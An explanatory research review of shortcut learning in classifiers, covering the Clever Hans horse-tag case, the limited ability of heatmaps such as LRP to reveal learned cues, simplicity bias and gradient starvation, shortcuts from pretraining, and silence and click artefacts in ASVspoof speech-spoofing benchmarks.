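SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane pictures whose heatmaps highlighted these strips. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this pattern when they looked through the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The strips are a processing artefact, but they work as a shortcut only because aeroplanes often appear against a clear sky.

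The researchers then replaced the padding with mirror images of the photograph's contents, random noise, a random plain colour or sky blue. They also tried cropping pictures to a square instead of padding them. On average, every alternative lowered the "aeroplane" score of the aeroplane pictures. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random colour did.

Noise might have lowered the score because it was unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity less easily explains the results for the other classes. Adding plain padding of a suitable colour to pictures without an aeroplane raised their "aeroplane" score. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which need it at the sides. This is consistent with the network having learned to use sky at the top and bottom of a picture as evidence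 of an aeroplane.

These tests measured changes in the average score, not in the number of correct answers. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not think the network depended mainly on the padding, which may have contributed little to its AP of 88% for aeroplanes. Still, they could not have discovered the cue from the AP, and the outside-to-inside ratio would have led them to the wrong conclusion.

### Heatmaps of cats and dogs

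In the horse and aeroplane cases, the heatmaps highlighted a cue that the model used. These cases don't show how often heatmaps highlight cues that a model has not learned to use. Measuring that requires models that differ only in whether the cue helped predict the label during training. Clark and colleagues trained such models on their photographs of cats and dogs.

The networks trained with the watermark mostly on dogs had learned to use it, since they did worse on test pictures where it was no longer more common on dogs. If heatmaps show what a model has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more for these networks than for those trained with it on half the pictures of each animal or on no pictures at all.

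The researchers prepared 1,440 test pictures in two versions, one with the watermark and one without. They made heatmaps with five methods: LRP with the ε-rule, LRP with the αβ-rule, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and Deconvolution. For comparison, they also ran a Laplace filter, an edge detector that uses no trained model.

They measured each heatmap by its relative importance on the watermark (RIW), which is the average importance of the watermark's pixels divided by the average for the whole picture. An RIW of 1 means that the watermark's area is nothing special, and 2 means that its pixels score twice the average. These are the results for the two versions of LRP, averaged over cats and dogs:

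| Training pictures | ε-rule, watermark absent | ε-rule, watermark present | αβ-rule, watermark absent | αβ-rule, watermark present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Watermark on half of each | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| No watermark | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The heatmaps highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks, and most strongly for those trained without watermarks, which could not have learned to use it. The watermark's RIW was about 1.7 with the edge detector, the same as with LRP for the networks trained with the watermark on half of each class.

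Clark and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had appeared more often on dogs in training or equally often on both animals explained only 2% to 3%. They conclude that heatmaps mostly reflect salience (how much a feature stands out in the picture) and only slightly reflect what the model has learned.

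The figure of 2% to 3% makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it covers both copies of every test picture. Half of those copies had no watermark to highlight, so the training could make little difference for them. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that the training explained about 15% of the variation among watermarked pictures for the ε-rule and 19% for the αβ-rule.

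That is still too little for a person to rely on. Suppose someone guesses from one watermarked picture's RIW whether the watermark had favoured dogs in training. Using the midpoint between the two averages as the threshold, they would be right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Each RIW score in the study also averages five networks, so judging a single network would probably be harder.

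The heatmaps also failed to reveal the shortcut in pictures without a watermark. For the networks that had learned it, a missing watermark was evidence for "cat", and the watermark would always have been in the same place. Yet the heatmaps gave that area only average importance, or barely more.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the brightness scale, so that white was stored as 0 and black as 1. Networks trained on these pictures performed about as well as before. But under the ε-rule, the bright watermark now made its area less relevant instead of more. This may be because a pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, so a pixel stored as a small number tends to receive little relevance. Gradient SHAP did the same. The αβ-rule and Deconvolution still highlighted the watermark, perhaps because they respond more to its edges.

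Another experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with overall picture brightness as the misleading cue. For networks that learned the cue, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced test pictures. With every method except Deconvolution, the importance of brightness in the heatmaps depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, whether or not the network had learned the cue.

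### How far this reaches the horse case

These findings leave the main evidence about the horse classifier intact. Removing the tag from a horse photograph and adding it to a picture of a car changed the classifier's answers, and neither test depends on heatmaps. They do weaken the evidence that rests on heatmaps alone, such as the average heatmap for the class and the SpRAy groups. A conspicuous tag in the same corner of many pictures might have produced both patterns even if the classifier had hardly used it.

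The deep network's heatmap is also hard to explain by salience alone. For the same tagged photograph, it highlighted the horse and not the tag, as one would expect if heatmaps reflected what each model used. The different LRP rules complicate the comparison, but they may not explain the result. The deep network's heatmaps used the αβ-rule, which highlighted watermarks strongly in the experiments with cats and dogs. The size of the pictures might matter more. The deep network's pictures were 227 pixels across, while the Fisher vector classifier's could be up to 480 pixels long, so the tag's lettering may have been too blurred in the smaller pictures to stand out.

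Salience alone doesn't explain why the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the padding around aeroplanes either. The padding was a plain strip of sky, which an edge detector would ignore. Part of the response may have come from the strip's brightness or from the seam where it met the photograph, but the tests with different padding showed that the network did respond to the padding.

The experiments by Clark and colleagues also differ from the horse case in several ways:

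- They tested one small type of network with three convolutional layers, and did not test a Fisher vector classifier.
- They ignored whether importance was positive or negative. If half of a watermark's pixels score +2 and the other half −2, its total relevance is zero, but its average absolute importance is 2. The horse heatmaps showed strong positive relevance at the tag, which is more specific.
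- Their watermark covered 1,983 of the picture's 16,384 pixels, or 12%, which is a lot for a copyright notice.
- They used each method's default settings.

The αβ LRP settings that Clark and colleagues use match those used in 2019 for the deep network, whose heatmap did not highlight the watermark. The 2019 heatmap that highlighted it came from the Fisher vector classifier and used other rules, so Clark and colleagues are not quite right to describe their settings as identical to the ones that revealed the watermark.

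LRP's developers would probably object to the use of default settings. In *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026), Anders, Neumann and colleagues, including Lapuschkin, write that LRP performs well "provided the method is used to its full potential". They published this in January, a month before the cat and dog study, and LRP's developers don't seem to have replied directly to the study since. Clark and colleagues anticipate the objection. They argue that if a method is tuned by choosing the settings whose heatmaps best match objects that people have marked in advance, it may fail to reveal cues that nobody thought to mark, which are the ones that matter most when looking for unknown shortcuts. This seems a strong reply to that kind of tuning, but a better rule, chosen on other grounds, could still separate their networks more clearly.

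### Cues that nobody is looking for

Earlier work had raised doubts about heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to a single class as a cue. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to pictures of other classes and measured how often the network's answer switched to the cue's class. They classed networks that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the cue, and those that switched less than 10% of the time as normal.

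They then measured how closely heatmaps of tagged pictures matched an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match, and anything above 0.75 is high similarity:

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
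| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But for dogs, they highlighted it almost as strongly when the network did not rely on it, and the plain gradient method did so even more strongly. The difference was clearer for the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but the false positives they found resemble those in the later experiments with cats and dogs.

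The methods did worse when the inspector had no pictures with the cue, and none of them reliably revealed the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps of a classifier that relied on a cue gave it a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. Only people who had received the warning and used a different method, which tests for concepts named in advance, tended to reject the faulty classifier, giving it a median rating of 2.

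The copyright tag was easier to find than many of these cues because it was visible and appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Someone who inspects the heatmaps of ten randomly chosen horse photographs has an 89% chance of seeing at least one with a tag. If only 1% carried it, the chance would be about 10%. The person would not need to know about the tag beforehand, but would need to notice the bright corner in the heatmap and ask what caused it.

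*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues and proposing a way to compare different types of method on this task. But researchers often still specify the cue in advance. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) tests a way to remove a watermark from training data and uses LRP heatmaps to compare networks before and after. The researchers identify what to remove with a mask of the watermark's exact position, which stands in for human oversight. This can test whether removal works once someone has found the watermark, but not whether they could find it in the first place.

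Some cues have no position for a heatmap to mark. In *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images with four kinds of artificial cue: specks of dust, a slight change of colour, distortion at the edges and a faint pattern like that of a faulty camera sensor. On chest X-rays with three possible labels, any one of the four cut test accuracy from about 94% to between 34% and 36%, close to guessing.

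They then measured how far each network's heatmaps differed from those of a network trained on clean pictures. Heatmaps from two networks trained on clean pictures also differ somewhat, so they used that difference as a control. With SmoothGrad, the control difference was 7.5. The difference was 15.9 for the sensor pattern, but only 8.4 for the colour change and 8.1 for the edge distortion, both well within the normal variation. The colour change had ruined the network but barely altered its heatmaps, perhaps because it affected the whole picture and left no particular place to highlight.

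Müller and colleagues stress in their abstract that even simple shortcuts are hard to detect with such methods, and in their conclusion that the methods can indicate them. Both statements fit the results, depending on the cue. The test also requires a second network trained on clean data. The researchers had one because they had added the cues themselves, but a developer whose only dataset contains an unknown artefact would not have one.

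## Why do models learn such cues?

Models learn cues like the copyright tag because these cues improve their predictions on the training data. Neural networks often rely on a feature that is easy to extract even when a harder one predicts the label better. Pretraining on a larger set of images gives a model other features to use, which may be why the deep network ignored the tag. But pretraining also introduces its own shortcuts, and larger models don't reliably avoid them.

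### How much the tag tells a classifier

Suppose the tag appears on 20% of the horse photographs and 0.1% of the others, and 5.5% of all photographs show a horse. The 0.1% figure is an assumption, but the others are close to those for Pascal VOC 2007. The test set would then contain about 55 tagged photographs of horses and 5 of other things, so a tagged photograph would have a 55 in 60 chance of showing a horse, or about 92%.

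Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that makes it easy to add other evidence. The odds of a horse are 0.055/0.945, or about 0.058, before the classifier looks at the picture. The tag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the tag appears on horse photographs than on others. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

| | Likelihood ratio | Change in log-odds | Probability of a horse |
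|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present | 0.2/0.001 = 200 | +5.3 | 92% |
| Tag absent | 0.8/0.999 = 0.80 | −0.22 | 4.5% |

The tag's presence therefore strongly affects the model's classification, while its absence has little effect, so a cue found in only a fifth of a class's images can determine how the model classifies images that contain it.

The rest of the picture also affects the probability. If a sports car on a meadow puts the log-odds of a horse at −5 (a probability of 0.7%), the tag raises them to +0.3, or 57%. If a car on a city street puts them at −8, the tag raises the probability to only about 6%. These calculations assume that the tag and the other evidence are independent given the label. The result also depends on how rare the tag is in photographs without horses. If 1% of them carried it, the likelihood ratio would be 20 and the tag alone would give a probability of only 54%.

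Neural network classifiers usually learn by reducing cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model that gives every photograph a 5.5% chance of showing a horse has an average loss of 0.213. A model that uses only the tag can reduce this to 0.183, which is 14% lower. The Fisher vector classifier uses a different measure of error, but it can also make fewer mistakes by using the tag.

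These calculations don't depend on whether the tag will appear in future photographs. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that two causal explanations can fit the same training data perfectly but differ on which feature will remain reliable.

A cue's effect also depends on how many examples carry it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras after watermarking different shares of the pictures. When the share was 25%, accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without the watermark. As the share rose, the difference grew to 50 points, with the networks answering "zebra" if the watermark was present and "horse" if it was absent. If a cue covers only part of a class, a model must classify many examples, like the untagged horses, in some other way.

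### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks can rely on a shortcut even when it is less informative than the proper features. They built datasets in which they could measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed for a boundary that uses the feature to separate the classes as well as possible.

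One dataset described each example by 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separated them. The two classes alternated in five bands along each of the other 49 numbers, so separating them required four cut-offs. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough for perfect accuracy. Several types of network were trained on this dataset. Shuffling the first number among the test examples reduced their performance to chance, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference, so the networks had learned only the simplest feature.

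In another version, the simple feature could give only 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, could still give 100%. The networks again used only the simple feature and got about 95% of the test examples right. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100%, so they were capable of learning the bands. With the simple feature present, they classified between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, presumably because they memorised many of the ambiguous ones. This left little training error to push them towards the better features.

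The researchers repeated the first test with pictures. Each picture in one class showed a handwritten 0 above a car, and each picture in the other showed a 1 above a truck. Four large image networks classified the pictures by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicle to go on.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such experiments relied on partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden layer, but it is harder to say how simple a feature is in an ordinary photograph. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that misleading cues are usually the simple ones. This seems plausible for a printed tag, which looks much the same in every picture, while horses vary in pose,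 colour and size.

### Gradient starvation

A possible mechanism is gradient starvation, in which learning one feature leaves too little gradient to learn another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory for networks trained with cross-entropy loss.

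Let *m* be the strength of a model's score in favour of the correct label. For a choice between two labels, the loss on one example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the example's influence on the model's weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). When the score favours neither label, *m* is 0 and this factor is 0.5. If the tag then raises *m* to 5, the factor falls to about 0.007. The photograph then has roughly 1/75 of its earlier influence on every weight, including those that could have been used to detect the shape of a horse.

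Pezeshki and colleagues state this as d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) < 0, where *s*₁ is the strength of the first feature and *z*₂ is the trained network's response to the second. Strengthening the first feature therefore weakens the network's use of the second. They prove this for a simplified case with two labels and two linked features, in a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

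Their best-known experiment uses the red and green handwritten digits mentioned earlier. The network had to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a digit's shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% of one group of training pictures and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A normally trained network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in testing.

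Colour was more reliable than shape in the training data, so this does not show that the network chose an easy cue over a more reliable one. Better evidence for gradient starvation comes from a second network, which the researchers trained with a penalty on large output scores. The penalty stops the model from becoming very confident, so examples keep some of their influence on training. This network scored 68.4% in testing. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the misleading cue. The second had also learned the shapes and was less confident about colour, so the shapes could outweigh it. However, the researchers tuned the penalty on the test conditions, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut could not do.

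They illustrate the problem with a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network trained on the book can get every answer right by following the arrows, so learning chess would not improve its training score. In their view, the harm is that the network fails to learn chess, not that it learns to follow the arrows.

The copyright tag could not have had this effect on the whole horse class, because only about 57 of the 287 horse photographs in the training set would have carried it. The other 230 would still have pushed the classifier to learn about horses, riders and hurdles. Starvation can also keep a model from learning the tag. If the model already recognises most horses, the tagged photographs have little influence left to teach it the tag.

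### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons a model might use a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label in the training data, and availability is how easily the model can extract it. They argue that a feature's "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes the two.

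They generated data with two features whose predictivity and availability they could set separately. To make a feature more available, they increased its scale in the input, which could stand for a larger object or a repeated pattern. They then compared each model with the statistically best classifier for the same data. That classifier may also use the shortcut to some extent, so they define shortcut bias as any reliance on the shortcut beyond that level.

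When one feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and another 85%, networks relied too heavily on the less reliable one if its scale was 64 times larger. This bias was greater in deeper networks and small in linear models. A similar effect appeared in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. An image network relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even when that colour was the less reliable guide to the label.

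They also derived a rule for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Let *a* be a feature's availability and *μ* a measure of its predictivity, which is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 0.67 for one that is right 75% of the time. The network is biased towards the more available feature if that feature also has the larger product *aμ*. Suppose the 90% feature has an availability of 1 and the 75% feature has an availability of 2. Their products are 1.28 and 1.35, so the network is biased towards the 75% feature. If that feature were right only 70% of the time, its *μ* would be 0.52 and its product 1.05, and the bias would be towards the 90% feature. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size in practice.

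Hermann and colleagues trained a network on more realistic pictures to classify birds shown against land or water. The network relied on the background more than was justified by how well the background predicted the class. Making the bird larger, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting.

The two properties are harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label. The measure can also miss a shortcut that a network learns after another. Availability therefore helps explain a known shortcut, but is less useful for predicting which of many cues a model will learn.

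### Why only one horse classifier used the tag

The Fisher vector classifier's design probably made the tag highly available. The software describes each quarter of a photograph separately, so a tag in the bottom-left quarter that covers 1% of the picture covers 4% of that quarter. Before classification, it also replaces each number in the Fisher vector with its square root, keeping the sign, which boosts small values relative to large ones. If ordinary texture produces a value of 0.64 and the tag's lettering 0.04, the ratio between them falls from 16 to 4.

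The classifier's final stage is linear, and Hermann and colleagues found little availability bias in linear models. Any excessive reliance on the tag therefore probably came from the classifier's fixed early steps and the small number of training photographs. Its poor scores on dogs and sheep also suggest that its edge statistics did not describe animals well, leaving more errors that the tag could correct.

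Lapuschkin and colleagues gave two reasons why the deep network ignored the tag: its higher accuracy made context unnecessary, and learning many classes at once favoured features of natural objects over details such as lettering. The first reason is weak for horses, since the two models' scores differed by barely a point, and the second is more convincing. After training on ImageNet, the network may have fitted the horse photographs quickly with features it already had, leaving little error for the tag to reduce.

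But pretraining was not the only difference. The tag may have been rarer in the 2012 photographs the network learned from. Some training crops would also have cut off the tag, and half of all crops were mirror images, which would have moved the tag to the other side and reversed its letters. Testing the effect of pretraining would require training two copies of the same network on the same photographs in the same way, with only one copy pretrained beforehand.

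Whatever protected the network from the tag did not protect it from shortcuts in general, since it used the padding around aeroplanes.

### Shortcuts from pretraining

Many image models now learn first from huge collections without task-specific labels. Developers then train a small classifier on the list of numbers, or representation, that the model produces for each picture. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines three such models. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match differently cropped and altered versions of the same picture.

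The researchers used a version of LRP that shows which parts of two pictures make their representations similar. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score depended on a logo in the bottom-left corner, much as the horse classifier had used the tag. For pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people in the pictures. The researchers then tested classifiers built on each model, using pictures in which the logo or the presence of people no longer helped. They compared these with a network of the same design that had learned from labels. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the classes:

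| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. Text in a picture often helps CLIP find the right caption, and a person in the centre of a picture helps SimCLR and Barlow Twins match two crops of it. The table fits this explanation, since only CLIP lost much accuracy when the logo appeared. But CLIP also learned from a different dataset, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

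Their medical example is harder to interpret. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy. On X-rays from the more varied of its two sources, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected cases. The similarity maps highlighted text on the scans. However, every positive X-ray came from the more varied source, while most of the negative ones came from the other. A model without pretraining could therefore have learned to identify the source too, and the researchers do not report a comparison with one.

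Pretraining can also help. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), researchers added a different symbol to chest X-rays for each of five labels. The symbols gave the correct labels on 81% of the training pictures and the opposite labels on 9%. Pretraining on images and text reduced reliance on the symbols. This need not contradict the results for CLIP, because a company's name on a truck may well appear in a caption, while an arbitrary symbol added later has no connection to the text.

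Watermarks remain a problem in much larger collections than Pascal VOC. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) reports that many models, from ordinary ImageNet networks to large pretrained ones, associate a watermark with the ImageNet class "carton". Adding the watermark to the test pictures lowered accuracy by 10.7 percentage points on average, and from 76.1% to 49.4% for the widely used ResNet-50. Some of this loss may come from the watermark covering part of the picture, but pretraining did not make the models immune.

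### Larger models and larger datasets

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that, like CLIP, connect pictures with text. In one test, the models had to identify hair colour, which is correlated with gender in the image collection. In another, they had to classify cars as urban or country types, where the background and a nearby object could both be misleading. For example, a pickup truck might appear on a city street beside a traffic light. For these tests, the researchers scored each model by its lowest accuracy on any combination of class and cues.

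They then calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that larger always goes with better and 0 means no consistent relationship:

| | ImageNet accuracy | Hair colour, hardest group | Car type, hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition, but no better at resisting two misleading cues at once. In 26 comparisons where only the model's size differed, the larger model scored 4.2 points lower on average on the hardest group of cars. But it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, which suggests that size has no reliable effect on this group. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show what happens at much larger sizes.

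The training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% on the hardest group of cars, against 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the two sets of models also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't justify that conclusion. They did find the same general pattern when comparing models that differed only in their training data.

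More data does not help if it contains stronger misleading correlations. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues studied the usually invisible traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels (*Invisible Shortcuts*, 2026). In one collection of captioned pictures, for example, football photographs tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The link between compression settings and subject was slightly stronger in the full ImageNet collection than in its smaller, 1,000-class version. Models trained on the full collection were also more sensitive to compression.

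Other differences between the two collections could explain this, so the researchers created the correlation themselves. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and varied how often pictures used their class's setting. Knowing the setting could only narrow the answer to about 45 classes, but networks learned to use it. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same correlation and eventually fell on the original ones. The networks also became better at identifying the camera's make, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

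Stojnić and colleagues point out that this sensitivity can be useful. It partly explains why some pretrained models are good at telling generated images from real photographs, a task where faint traces of processing may be legitimate evidence.

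## Which cues gave away the labels in speech spoofing benchmarks?

The clearest cues were in the parts of the recordings without speech. In a 2017 benchmark of replayed speech, many genuine recordings began with a click or a pause that the spoofed ones lacked. In a 2019 benchmark of synthetic speech, the genuine recordings had much longer silences at the start and end. Classifying these recordings by the length of the opening silence alone gives an equal error rate of about 15%, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger detectors also respond to silence, but at least some of them use how it sounds as well as how long it lasts, and the sound can be legitimate evidence of spoofing.

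### The ASVspoof challenges

Automatic speaker verification checks from a person's voice whether they are who they claim to be. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which teams build countermeasures against attacks on such systems. It has had three kinds of task:

- In physical access, the attacker plays a recording of the victim into the system's microphone. This is a replay attack.
- In logical access, the attacker bypasses the microphone and feeds computer-generated speech straight into the system. The speech comes from text-to-speech software, which reads out a text in the victim's voice, or from voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another.
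- In the deepfake task, the speech is also computer-generated, but there is no speaker verification system to attack.

According to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), which describes that year's data, the 2015 challenge covered synthetic and converted speech and the 2017 challenge covered replay. The 2019 challenge had logical and physical access tasks. According to its plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the next edition added a deepfake task and sent the logical access recordings over telephone and internet-call networks.

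Voice conversion starts from a real recording and usually keeps its pauses, whereas text-to-speech starts from text and has to create any silence.

### Clicks and tones in the 2017 replay data

In the first version of the 2017 data, some genuine recordings began with a run of exact zeros, which the replayed copies lacked. *A Study On Convolutional Neural Network Based End-To-End Replay Anti-Spoofing* (2018) reports that these zeros strongly influenced a model's predictions. The organisers then released a corrected version.

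Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, inspected all 4,724 training and development recordings in the corrected version, along with the genuine recordings in the evaluation set. More than 60 papers had already used the dataset. They found that about 60% of the genuine training recordings began with noise, music or silence, while 69% of the spoofed ones had speech within the first 0.3 seconds. Other artefacts were also much more common in one class:

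| Artefact at the start of a training recording | Genuine | Spoofed |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 36.4% | 2.5% |
| Telephone keypad tone | 0% | 45.6% |
| More than 0.01 seconds of exact zeros | 19.1% | 0% |

The tones came from the way the collectors made the replayed recordings. They joined many genuine recordings into one file, separated by tones, and replayed it. They then used the tones to cut the result back into separate recordings, but parts of some tones remained.

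Chettri and colleagues trained five countermeasures on the data and edited the test recordings. When they cut the first 0.1 seconds from genuine evaluation recordings that began with a click, the larger of their two convolutional networks misclassified as spoofed 23% of those it had previously classified correctly. The other four models misclassified between 6.5% and 12%.

Cutting out the tones had almost no effect. At most 2.2% of the spoofed development recordings changed class, although nearly half of the spoofed training recordings had a tone. Chettri and colleagues suggest that replaying a recording leaves enough other traces for the models to detect. The models didn't need the tone to classify most of these recordings, but they may still have learned to associate it with spoofing. Adding the tone to genuine recordings would test that more directly.

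Cutting the audio before the first word and after the last had the largest effect. It raised the share of genuine evaluation recordings that the models wrongly rejected by 22 to 40 percentage points.

An attacker could also exploit the click. Chettri and colleagues copied 0.1 seconds from the start of one genuine training recording and pasted it onto spoofed recordings that the models had detected. This let a further 15% to 48% of all spoofed evaluation recordings pass as genuine, depending on the model. The convolutional networks may have been especially vulnerable because they repeated short recordings to fill a fixed length, which also repeated the click.

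As a remedy, the researchers retrained the models on recordings cut to run from the first word to the last. They then cut the test recordings in the same way and added the click to all of them, genuine and spoofed. These are the EERs on the evaluation set for four of the models:

| Model | Original, ordinary test | Original, cut and click added | Retrained, cut test | Retrained, cut and click added |
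|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger convolutional network | 10.7% | 36.2% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 13.4% | 22.6% | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 13.7% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| Support vector machine | 15.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

Chettri and colleagues conclude that retraining made all their models more robust, which is clearest for the larger network. But the original support vector machine did slightly better than the retrained one after they added the click. The click also raised the retrained smaller network's EER from 14.8% to 21.0%, even though the network had been retrained on recordings with the clicks at the start removed. Some of the click's effect may therefore come from domain shift rather than a learned shortcut.

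### Silence at the end of replayed recordings

In the 2019 physical access data, silence was instead a sign of spoofing. Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, found that a network did much better on the last four seconds of each recording (5.98% EER on the development set) than on the first four (10.77%). The spoofed recordings tended to end with longer runs of exact zeros.

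When the researchers removed these zeros from the test recordings, the EER of the network that used the last four seconds rose from 5.98% to 19.8%, which shows how much the network had depended on the silence. When they removed the zeros from the training recordings as well, the EER was 12.85%, so the network could partly compensate by learning other cues.

A run of exact zeros suggested a genuine recording in the first version of the 2017 data and a replayed one in the 2019 data. A detector that learned this rule from one dataset would tend to misclassify recordings with such runs in the other.

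### The length of silence in synthetic speech

Müller and colleagues found the best-known case in the 2019 logical access data, where genuine recordings had longer silences at both ends than many synthetic ones. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) measured the silence at the start of recordings in the evaluation set. The median was 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for spoofed ones.

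Müller and colleagues attribute this to how developers train text-to-speech systems. Developers usually trim the silence from training recordings because pauses of arbitrary length make learning harder, so the systems produce speech with no silence at the ends. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on common practice, not on tests of the systems in the dataset.

Fake speech does not always contain less silence than genuine speech. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined another collection of fake speech, in which recordings from a system using Tacotron 2, a well-known text-to-speech model, contained about as much silence as the genuine ones. Two systems in the 2019 data also used Tacotron 2, but their recordings contained far less silence than the genuine ones.

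Müller and colleagues tested how well the length of silence predicts the label by training a small neural network whose only input was the number of seconds of silence at the start of a recording. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units and reached an equal error rate (EER) of 15.12% on the evaluation set and 31.09% on the development set.

The difference between these two results follows largely from the mix of attacks. Suppose that a share *k* of the spoofed recordings has silences just like those in genuine recordings, and that the rest have none. A threshold that rejects a fraction *m* of the genuine recordings will then accept *k*(1 − *m*) of the spoofed ones. The two error rates are equal when

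*m* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

Three of the 13 attack methods in the evaluation set use voice conversion. If each method supplies the same number of recordings, *k* is 3/13 and the EER is about 19%. In the development set, three of the six methods (two voice conversion and one text-to-speech) produce about as much silence as genuine speech, so *k* is 1/2 and the EER is 33%. Müller and colleagues' network had a slightly lower EER in both sets, so the opening silence probably also helped it identify some of the converted recordings.

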